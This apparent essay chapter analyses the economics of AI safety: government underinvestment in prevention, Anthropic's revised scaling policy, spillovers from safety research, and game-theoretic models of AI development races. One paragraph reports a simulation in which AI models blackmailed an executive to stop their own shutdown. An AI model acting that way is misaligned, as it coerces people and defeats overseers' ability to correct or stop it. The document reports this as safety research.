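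Leigh, a member of the Australian government, suggests that a country of Australia's size should specialise. It could, for example, become very good at testing AI systems and share the results through the international network of AI safety institutes. Specialising would suit best-shot problems, where one excellent effort is worth more than ten mediocre ones.

Governments also compete with one another over AI, so a country that holds back may fall behind. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, thinks that the United States and China should try to reach an agreement, and that even if they fail, the United States has no reason to develop AI at full speed.

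Free-riding does not explain why large countries neglect dangers that would cost them far more than prevention. Pandemics are the clearest example. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year.

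That comes to at most about $16 billion a year worldwide. Five per cent of world output was about $4.4 trillion, so the preparation would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic every 275 years, even without counting deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic was only a century earlier.

Leigh lists SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that preceded COVID-19. Many rich countries were still short of protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived. An independent panel on the world's response counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Governments had never implemented most of those recommendations.

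Governments underinvest in prevention partly because it wins few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. American taxpayers would have received most of that benefit, so free-riding between countries cannot explain the underinvestment.

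Leigh explains that governments gain little politically from preventing a catastrophe, because they cannot easily take credit for something that did not happen. Individual voters also have little reason to study global risks, since one vote will hardly affect those risks. Attention to the danger is therefore a kind of public good, and people undersupply it too.

The disaster evidence may not fully apply to AI. Storms and floods come often, and relief gives politicians a popular alternative to prevention, but after extinction there would be nobody left to help. Still, as with disaster prevention, a government that paid to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to show voters what it had achieved. Cooperation sometimes works anyway, as it did with smallpox, where countries could count the remaining cases and knew when they had finished.

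### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI developer Anthropic has had a public, voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk since 2023. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause training if a model's capabilities required better security than it had in place.

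A footnote allowed an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic did this, it would admit how high the total risk was and urge the American government to regulate.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone from the 24 February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy describes a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

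It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival, but it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

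Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and an extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to implement some of the stronger safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible".

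Anthropic's commitments suggest that it sees reducing AI risk as a weakest-link problem rather than a total-effort one. Under total effort, a developer would spend more on safety when its rivals spent less, because each dollar would then remove more risk. Anthropic instead promises to match careful rivals but not to hold back alone if they are careless, which is how a developer would behave under weakest link. Its promise to wait when it is ahead also fits, because when only one developer has a dangerous model, the risk depends on that developer alone.

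The weakest-link model describes theft and misuse reasonably well, but it fits accidents with a developer's own systems less well. If Anthropic's models added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of the $20 trillion catastrophe, they would add $20 billion in expected harm, even if its rivals created ten times as much risk. A developer that disregards its share because the total is already high is reasoning like a free-rider, and if every developer does so, the total never comes down.

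Anthropic argues that falling behind would make the world less safe. That may be true if its rivals are more reckless and would use the time to gain ground. But any developer that believes it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and some of them must be wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is avoiding a cost or sincerely expects a pause to backfire, because its policy could be the same either way.

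Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it says it was able to build alone at reasonable cost. Governance researchers Williams and Freund point out in their assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that the revision weakened only future commitments. Protection against theft by states, for instance, is now a recommendation to the industry. This roughly matches the theory's prediction that a company will provide the safety that is worth its own while and make the rest depend on what others do.

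The original policy was also an attempt to lead by example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Such leadership can work in Varian's weakest-link model. If the parties act in turn and can see what the others have done, they reach the highest level of effort they could have sustained separately. But that is only the level the least concerned party would choose for itself, so an example can spread cheap safeguards more easily than a costly pause.

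Williams and Freund at first objected that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause could have pushed others to act. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote had always given it a way out. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed new public reports on the risks of its models, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

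In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it later delayed training its next model. But its rivals cannot rely on such decisions when they choose how careful to be.

Anthropic also wrote in the February policy that the best solution was probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, and for countries to harmonise their rules. Williams and Freund agreed that the collective action problem was real, and argued that Anthropic should therefore have been pushing harder for regulation.

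## Safety research that rivals can use for free

Some safety spending funds research, such as work on how to tell whether a model is lying. Once a developer publishes a finding, its rivals can use it without paying. Developers therefore have too little reason to do this research, even if the law could make each of them pay for all the harm its own systems did.

Suppose five developers each have systems with a 0.2% chance of causing the $20 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $40 billion per developer. A new test for deception would cost $6 billion to develop and would cut the risk by a tenth for each developer that used it. That is worth $4 billion per developer, or $20 billion if all five use it. A developer that had to pay for all its own harm would gain only $4 billion from the test, so it wouldn't spend the $6 billion. It would go ahead if it could charge each of its four rivals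 a little over $500 million. A developer that could lose only $1 trillion would value its own use of the test at $200 million.

The $16 billion that the other four would gain is a spillover, the part of an innovation's value that reaches rivals or the public without payment. The larger the spillover, the lower the innovation's appropriability, which is the share of its value that the innovator captures.

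### Knowledge that nobody can fence off

The economist Richard Nelson explained in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) why companies neglect research of this kind. Nobody can predict where basic research will prove useful, and much of it helps companies in other lines of business, so a company with a wide range of products has the best chance of using what it finds. But Nelson noted that knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it freely, while a company recovers its costs by keeping others from using it. A country that relied on companies for basic research would have to accept very large ones, with near-monopolies in several markets.

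Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons why a market economy underinvests in research. Research is risky, the company that does it keeps only part of the value, and knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they know it, and by then they have no need to pay.

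Patents help when an inventor can recognise the invention in a rival's product, and secrecy helps when outsiders cannot work out a method from the product. Neither does much to protect a general fact such as "models trained this way learn to hide their reasoning", which a researcher who changed employers would take along. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which produces many facts like this. Basic findings also gain value later, because researchers can combine each new idea with the ones they already have, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco explained in *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998). Much of that later value goes to people other than those who made the original finding.

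### Measuring the spillover

Research can also hurt rivals. A company that improves its product may take customers from a competitor, which is a gain for the company but not for society. If most research only moved customers between companies, companies would do too much of it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) found a way to separate this effect from the benefit rivals get by using the research, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*.

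They measured how close companies were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. They based the technology score on patents. If one company has half its patents in chips and half in software, and another has all its patents in software, the two score 0.71 on a scale from 0 (no fields in common) to 1 (the same mix). If the second company has built up $10 billion of research, it adds $7.1 billion to the pool of research that the first might draw on. They used a similar score for sales to calculate the pool of research by competitors. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of security cameras could be close in technology but far apart in products. Such differences allow economists to distinguish knowledge spillovers from lost business.

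A booming field could raise every company's research and market value at once, which could be mistaken for a spillover. To rule this out, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for some companies but not others. They concluded that knowledge spillovers clearly outweigh the business taken from rivals, and that the social return to research is at least twice the private return.

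Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), using data up to 2015 on 1,985 American companies. An extra dollar of research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the company that paid for it. Research by technological neighbours raised a company's market value, while research by competitors lowered it. The gain from neighbours' research shrank by two-thirds when they relied on the tax changes, so a booming field probably explained part of it.

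These returns lead companies to underinvest. A company that needs to earn about 14% will reject a project that would return 5% to itself and another 50% to everyone else.

The true gap between social and private returns may be smaller than this, because companies license some of their knowledge and the standard method counts the licensee's benefit as a free spillover. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, collected data on such deals and found a smaller gap. In their sample, gains from trading technology explained about 10% of companies' revenue, according to a summary by the University of Groningen (2022). The same correction probably applies to little safety research, because nobody needs a licence to use a published method.

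All these figures come from ordinary corporate research and measure its effect on output, not on the risk of disaster. One result still suggests that spillovers between AI developers could be large. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies generate lower social returns because they work in technological niches. The leading AI developers, by contrast, train similar models on similar chips, so a safety method that works for one has a good chance of working for the rest.

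Andrew Leigh argued in his Australian Treasury lecture that spillovers skew innovation towards danger, because investment in more capable AI brings private profit while investment in defences benefits rivals and future generations. But capability research spills over too, so the skew depends on developers keeping a larger share of its value than they keep from work on defences. They do seem to guard capability research more closely. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, noted that by June 2023 most leading developers appeared to have stopped sharing what they learned about making models more capable. Their reasons may have included avoiding a race or the spread of dangerous technology, but secrecy also protects their profits.

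### Which safety research pays for itself

A developer can keep much more of the value of some kinds of safety research than of others. Nobody has measured the shares, but Arrow's reasoning suggests a rough ranking of the kinds.

| Safety work | Who else benefits | How the developer gets its money back |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, and misuse filters that customers want | Rivals that copy the general approach | Higher sales and prices |
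| Monitoring tools that work only with one company's systems | Rivals that borrow the idea and build their own | Fewer accidents, cheaper supervision |
| Published methods for detecting deception | Every developer that can apply them | Lower risk from its own models, some reputation |
| Negative results | Everyone who would have tried the same thing | Hardly at all |

Even among filters, the value a developer can keep depends on whom the filter protects. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't invent account balances, but it is less likely to pay extra for a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a biological weapon. The developer may still want that filter to avoid a scandal or satisfy a regulator.

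Negative results are the hardest to fund. Suppose one of five developers spends $50 million discovering that a promising way of detecting deception doesn't work. If it keeps quiet, the other four may each spend $50 million on the same method, wasting $200 million between them. The first developer gains little by warning its rivals, and may even prefer that they lose the time.

The most profitable safety work mostly prevents failures that customers would notice, so a developer could have a large safety budget and still do very little research on catastrophe.

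Publication counts are a partial measure of how much safety research companies do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, on average less than one a month per company. The companies published few or no papers on deliberately building misaligned models to study them, preventing failures when many AI systems interact, or designing systems to be safe from the start. Delaney, Guest and Williams did not expect the companies' incentives to pursue these subjects to grow much.

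The count is now more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to current output. It also omits unpublished research, so a low count could mean that a company does little research or that it publishes little of what it does. Companies sometimes have good reason not to publish, since the details of a misuse filter could help people get round it. The count also weighs every paper equally, regardless of how much the research cost or how many developers use it.

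### A provider and its customers

When accidents cost a company money directly, competition can lead it to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model and several firms that use it to make competing products. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots cut costs but sometimes give customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, after which the agency is fined or loses reputation. The paper leaves out catastrophes and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training.

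The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, does further training on its own version of the model, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's training and k is the firm's own. Training cannot reduce a, while b measures how costly the avoidable errors are and β how quickly training removes them. The provider's training is general, so it carries over imperfectly to each firm's task, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well. It helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

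A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Since every firm does this, much of the gain cancels out. Tsoy finds that the firms therefore invest more in training than would maximise the industry's total profit, and all of them would make more money if they agreed to train less. Bloom and his co-authors found the same business-taking effect in corporate research.

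Tsoy's other benchmark, market welfare, adds the benefit consumers get from the products. Whether firms invest too much by this standard depends on how similar their products are, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For five firms that do at least some training themselves, with β set to 1, Tsoy's formulas give the following results.

| Similarity of products | Safety level compared with the best for industry profit | Safety level compared with the best for market welfare |
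|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% higher | 13% lower |
| 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

The firms exceed the market-welfare level once similarity rises above about 0.6. When competition is weaker, they ignore too much of the benefit to consumers.

The provider's training helps all five firms, but the provider has already paid for it by the time they negotiate, and bargaining gives it only part of what the firms save. If it splits the gain evenly with each firm through a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it does only about a quarter as much training as in either benchmark, as long as the firms still do some training of their own. If it instead charges for each use and the firms' products are very similar (0.8), the figure falls to about an eighth, because fees per use raise a firm's cost per sale and lose it customers. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to train more, but each bargains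 separately. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and tax the firms that benefit.

In the model, firms make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so over a wide range this shortfall duplicates work and raises costs without making the products less safe. Safety suffers only if the provider would otherwise have done enough for the firms to stop their own training. If the firms already do no training, the provider can invest too much or too little, because its fees also reflect the customers that each firm takes from the others.

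If a government moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the fee rises to cover it and nothing else changes. Adding new liability increases safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it can reduce training by making the whole business less profitable. Neither of Tsoy's benchmarks counts uncompensated harm to customers. An appendix adds this harm, which can raise or lower the best level of training, since a costlier product also means fewer sales and fewer accidents.

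The model fits safety that customers want, the top row of the earlier table. It is less informative about research that leaks to other developers. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, and no provider copies another's methods. If providers could copy each other, each would presumably keep even less of the value of its training.

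### Why developers publish anyway

Developers should still share their safety research. The $6 billion test for deception would reduce expected harm by $4 billion if only one developer used it, and by $20 billion if all five did. Sharing the test would cost almost nothing. Arrow argued that the more of any invention's value a company keeps, the less use everyone else gets from it.

Sharing the test might also benefit the developer that paid for it. If a catastrophe caused by any of the five developers would wipe it out, the test is worth $1 billion to it when everyone uses it and only $200 million when it alone does. The developer therefore has a good reason to give away a test it already has, but not to spend $6 billion developing one. Public money could cover the difference without restricting who uses the test.

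Companies also do research to understand other people's research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), argued that a company needs expertise of its own to recognise and use outside findings, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Spillovers can therefore encourage research as well as discourage it.

Suppose a team of safety researchers costs a developer $80 million a year and produces findings worth $40 million to it. The developer would not hire the team for those findings alone. But if four rivals each publish a method worth $30 million to any company that can apply it, and the developer needs the team to apply them, the team is worth $160 million and the developer should hire it. Lucking and colleagues found that a company tended to do more research, relative to its sales, when its technological neighbours had done more. This fits the account, but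 a shared opportunity could produce the same pattern.

Absorptive capacity explains why a developer would employ safety researchers even if it could read its rivals' papers for free. It doesn't explain why the developer would publish anything, since the team can absorb just as much if it keeps its findings private. Hiring for absorptive capacity also favours people who can adapt existing methods over people who spend years on an unsolved problem, so if every developer hired mainly for this reason, less safety research would be published.

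A developer gets some private benefit from publishing safety research, even though rivals can use it for free. Its papers can attract staff and persuade customers and governments that it is careful. Many researchers want to publish, and some will accept less money to do so. Scott Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), compared job offers made to young biologists and found that employers who let them publish offered lower wages.

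Anthropic's blackmail experiment is a successful example of safety research that rivals can use for free. In a simulation, a model read in a company's email that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most leading models from other developers also blackmailed him most of the time. Anthropic had in effect paid for a safety test of its rivals' products, and it published the results in 2025. The experiment also brought Anthropic a good deal of attention, and Leigh was still describing it in his Australian Treasury lecture in 2026.

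But developers gain reputation from research that people notice, which may not be the research that lowers the risk most. A dramatic experiment attracts more interest than a careful report that a method failed, or than years of work to make a monitoring tool slightly more reliable. A developer that publishes for reputation also has reason to hold back results that make its own models look unusually dangerous, even though other developers may learn the most from them.

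## Competition between developers when a catastrophe would hit them all

Developers also compete to release more capable AI, and a developer that takes time over safety can fall behind. One might expect the danger itself to hold them back, because a developer's own managers would die if its system caused human extinction. A chemical company's managers, by contrast, can avoid drinking from the river it poisons. On this view, an AI catastrophe isn't an ordinary externality, and developers would race recklessly only if they didn't understand the risk.

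But a developer that suffers from a catastrophe still bears only part of its cost. The $1 trillion developer in the earlier example loses everything it has, which is only a twentieth of the social loss. The same applies to a founder who is afraid of dying. If the founder values their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the figure Jones uses, a 1% risk of extinction costs them $100 million. They would accept that risk for a gain of $1 billion, even though everyone else would face it too and get none of the money.

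People have taken a shared risk like this before. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts how scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction that would end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to live under the Nazis than take any such chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued when calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy" because the scientists could have been using the wrong physical model. A later hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.

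Economists and others have since built models of races in which a disaster hurts every competitor. They disagree about whether the shared danger restrains anyone, mainly because they make different assumptions about how rivals will behave.

### The first model of an AI race

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model that most later work builds on. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) set out its assumptions in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the best performance wins, and the probability that its system is safe equals the safety level it chose. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

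If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and suggests that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Doing so gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore stays ahead only if s is no higher than Δ/e.

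With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, and can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2 or lower. A disaster would ruin the leader in every case, but when enmity is high, extra caution would only let a less careful rival win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that when teams are bitter rivals, knowing one another's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues trace this to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also affects who wins, this knowledge often makes the race safer. Teams that are close still cut corners, but those that are far apart learn that they would gain little from doing so.

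### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is riskier when it arrives.

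When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose that being first is worth $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each developer $1 trillion, and AGI has a 10% chance of causing one. A developer with no rivals would expect to gain $90 billion and lose $100 billion, so it would not build AGI. But if four others will race anyway, staying out still means an expected loss of $100 billion. Joining them brings a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth $18 billion on average, which reduces the expected loss to $82 billion. All five would be better off if none raced.

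This reasoning assumes that the fifth developer doesn't make the race more dangerous. On these figures, joining stops being worthwhile if it raises the risk from 10% to more than about 11.8%.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many, so government limits on computing power could raise or lower the risk. A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down, which may leave all of them better off.

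Polborn's 2025 model gives the opposite result about the number of developers. Every developer has a product, and nobody wins by arriving first. Removing restrictions makes a product stronger but more dangerous. The least restricted product determines the risk for everyone, so a developer that is more cautious than the rest gives up strength without making anyone safer. All the developers end up equally reckless, and how reckless depends on the one that values winning most.

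In this model, a single developer would be safest, and two rivals are generally the worst case. If winning is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the pressure to loosen restrictions with five developers is about two-thirds of the pressure with two, and with ten it is a little over a third. The pressure falls because one developer's extra strength makes less difference to who wins. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends partly on whether the prize goes to the first product or the strongest. A newcomer that cared more about winning than anyone else could still raise the risk.

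### Why the shared loss can cancel out

Some people expect a large enough danger to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that its size may make no difference at all. He models two rivals, each of which can deploy AGI now or let the other go first. Deployment costs I. With probability π (pi) the system is safe and brings the leader V. Otherwise both rivals lose D. If second place is worth nothing, their expected payoffs are

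leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so that loss cancels out when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $50 billion and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The table shows how much AGI must be worth for deployment to make sense from three points of view.

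| Cost of a catastrophe to each rival | To a rival who expects the other to deploy | To a rival who could otherwise wait safely | To both rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $56 billion | $167 billion | $278 billion |
| $10 trillion | $56 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

If AGI is worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $60 billion and the follower $100 billion, so each wants to go first despite the expected loss. Tan calls the range where this happens the "suicide region". This region grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a rival who could wait safely would require a larger prize before going ahead, while the incentive to go first stays the same.

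He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war, so only the attacker expects to suffer retaliation. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

Distrust makes the race worse, because each developer can believe that it is the safer one. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe but its rival's has only an 85% chance. It would believe that going first cuts its expected loss by 5% of $1 trillion, or $50 billion. That would cover the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if its system earned nothing.

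One of the two remedies Tan considers is a deposit that only the leader stands to lose, so that it doesn't cancel out. In the example, the leader would have to risk $2 trillion for its decision to match the best one for both rivals. Tan acknowledges that a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin is impossible in practice, though smaller ones would still help.

Under his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe. But under the rule he proposes, anyone who deployed without independent safety certification would lose it. Because that loss would be certain, a $200 billion deposit would have the same effect as a $2 trillion deposit under the formula. Both figures count only the two rivals' losses. If everyone together would lose $20 trillion, the figures become $2 trillion under the rule and $20 trillion under the formula.

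The other remedy is a windfall clause, under which developers would promise in advance to share part of any extraordinary profits. If the follower in the example received 40% of AGI's value, neither rival would deploy before it was worthwhile for both together. The share needed approaches 50% as the catastrophe grows, because a rival that gets half the value either way has no reason to hurry.

Tan's model assumes, when calculating the follower's payoff, that the other side goes ahead with the same chance of disaster. If both waited, neither would lose anything. In the $100 billion example, a rival that trusted the other to wait would also wait, because going ahead would bring an expected loss of $60 billion.

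### Why the shared loss can deter

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that a high enough risk of catastrophe turns the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, into a stag hunt. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AI regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will help, but settles for smaller game if he doubts the other will.

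Suppose winning the race brings a gain W and a catastrophe brings a loss D, with probability p once somebody builds the system. If nobody builds it, both sides get zero. A developer whose rival holds back can expect, by building alone,

(1 − p)W − pD

It does better to hold back as well if this is negative, which happens when

p > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

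It is also an equilibrium for both developers to race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a developer values winning at W, losing at −W and a catastrophe at −9W. If both developers build, each is equally likely to win. A developer's expected payoffs, in multiples of W, are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −2.6 |
| Developer builds | −1.0 | −1.8 |

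How much a developer loses by falling behind a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because neither falls behind if both hold back. But it does affect how sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With these payoffs, it must be at least 44% sure. That figure rises to about 81% if the risk of catastrophe is 12%, just above the threshold, and falls to 11% if the risk is 50%.

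The threshold also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company worth $1 trillion that expected to gain another $1 trillion by winning would have a threshold of 50%. If its managers gave full weight to a social loss of $20 trillion, the threshold would fall to about 5%. So a developer restrained by fear of its own destruction can still accept far more risk than society would.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds a similar switch in a model of two countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one will reach AGI first and get A, while the other gets B, which is smaller. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first.

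Accelerating while the other country keeps to the baseline pace is worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the better chance of coming first is worth 16.

| Shared cost | Gain from accelerating if the other country does not | Gain from accelerating if the other country does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 30 | −14 | 16 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 30, each prefers to keep the baseline pace if the other does.

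The last column reproduces Tan's result. Once the other country has accelerated, both bear the shared cost anyway, so its size doesn't affect the decision. But this holds only because a second accelerating country adds no further risk in the model. If it added another 20 to the shared cost, accelerating would bring a loss of 4, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

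Abraham and colleagues also model repeated rounds, in which both countries earn something from less advanced AI until AGI arrives. With a shared cost of 10, the temptation to accelerate is worth 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds if the baseline pace earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating would. At 50%, the difference must be at least 6. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, although a threat to accelerate permanently after any breach can help.

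Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries choosing before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. But a race that has started can stop if each side can see that the other is stopping. What each side expects the other to do seems to matter more than whether the race has begun.

### Going slightly faster

In both the stag hunt and the RAND model, players choose between two options. Real developers can also release a model a month early or skip one round of tests, and such small steps are harder to deter.

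Suppose again that winning is worth W to a developer and a catastrophe would be a loss of 9W. Releasing a month early would raise the developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points. The expected gain is 5% of W and the expected loss is 1.8% of W, so it releases early. If five developers all do this, their chances of winning stay the same but the risk of catastrophe rises by a full point, which is an expected loss of 9% of W for each of them. Each small decision like this is a prisoner's dilemma, even if the choice between building and not building is a stag hunt.

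Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

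The difference arises because each developer bears only part of the danger it adds and because going faster improves its odds of winning. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize, averaged over two ways of separating the two causes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore measures how strong the contest would have to be, without showing that it is that strong. Developers would also move fast if they thought the danger was much smaller.

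When one developer in the model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House accord, don't slow the race. But if every developer published its capability research immediately, all would slow to the joint pace, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication takes time, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals.

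Developers in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end.

The main results concern equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and safety. If the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or keep pace with safety. At high levels, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing is not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint.

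Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, but by 5% if they developed AI no faster than safety work advanced. If the firms start level with each other and with safety work, and racing carries a constant risk of catastrophe above 5% a year, both do better at the slower pace. This counters the claim that self-interested companies can never restrain themselves.

The result depends on firms seeing each other's progress. If a firm can hide its capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot reliably see whether a rival has stopped, each may keep going in the hope that the other stops first.

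### Which case fits AI developers

The threat of a shared catastrophe does not deter a developer if its rivals will go ahead anyway and its own participation adds no risk. It can deter a developer that has good reason to believe a rival will hold back, or whose own participation would add enough risk. Evidence could help show which case AI is closer to.

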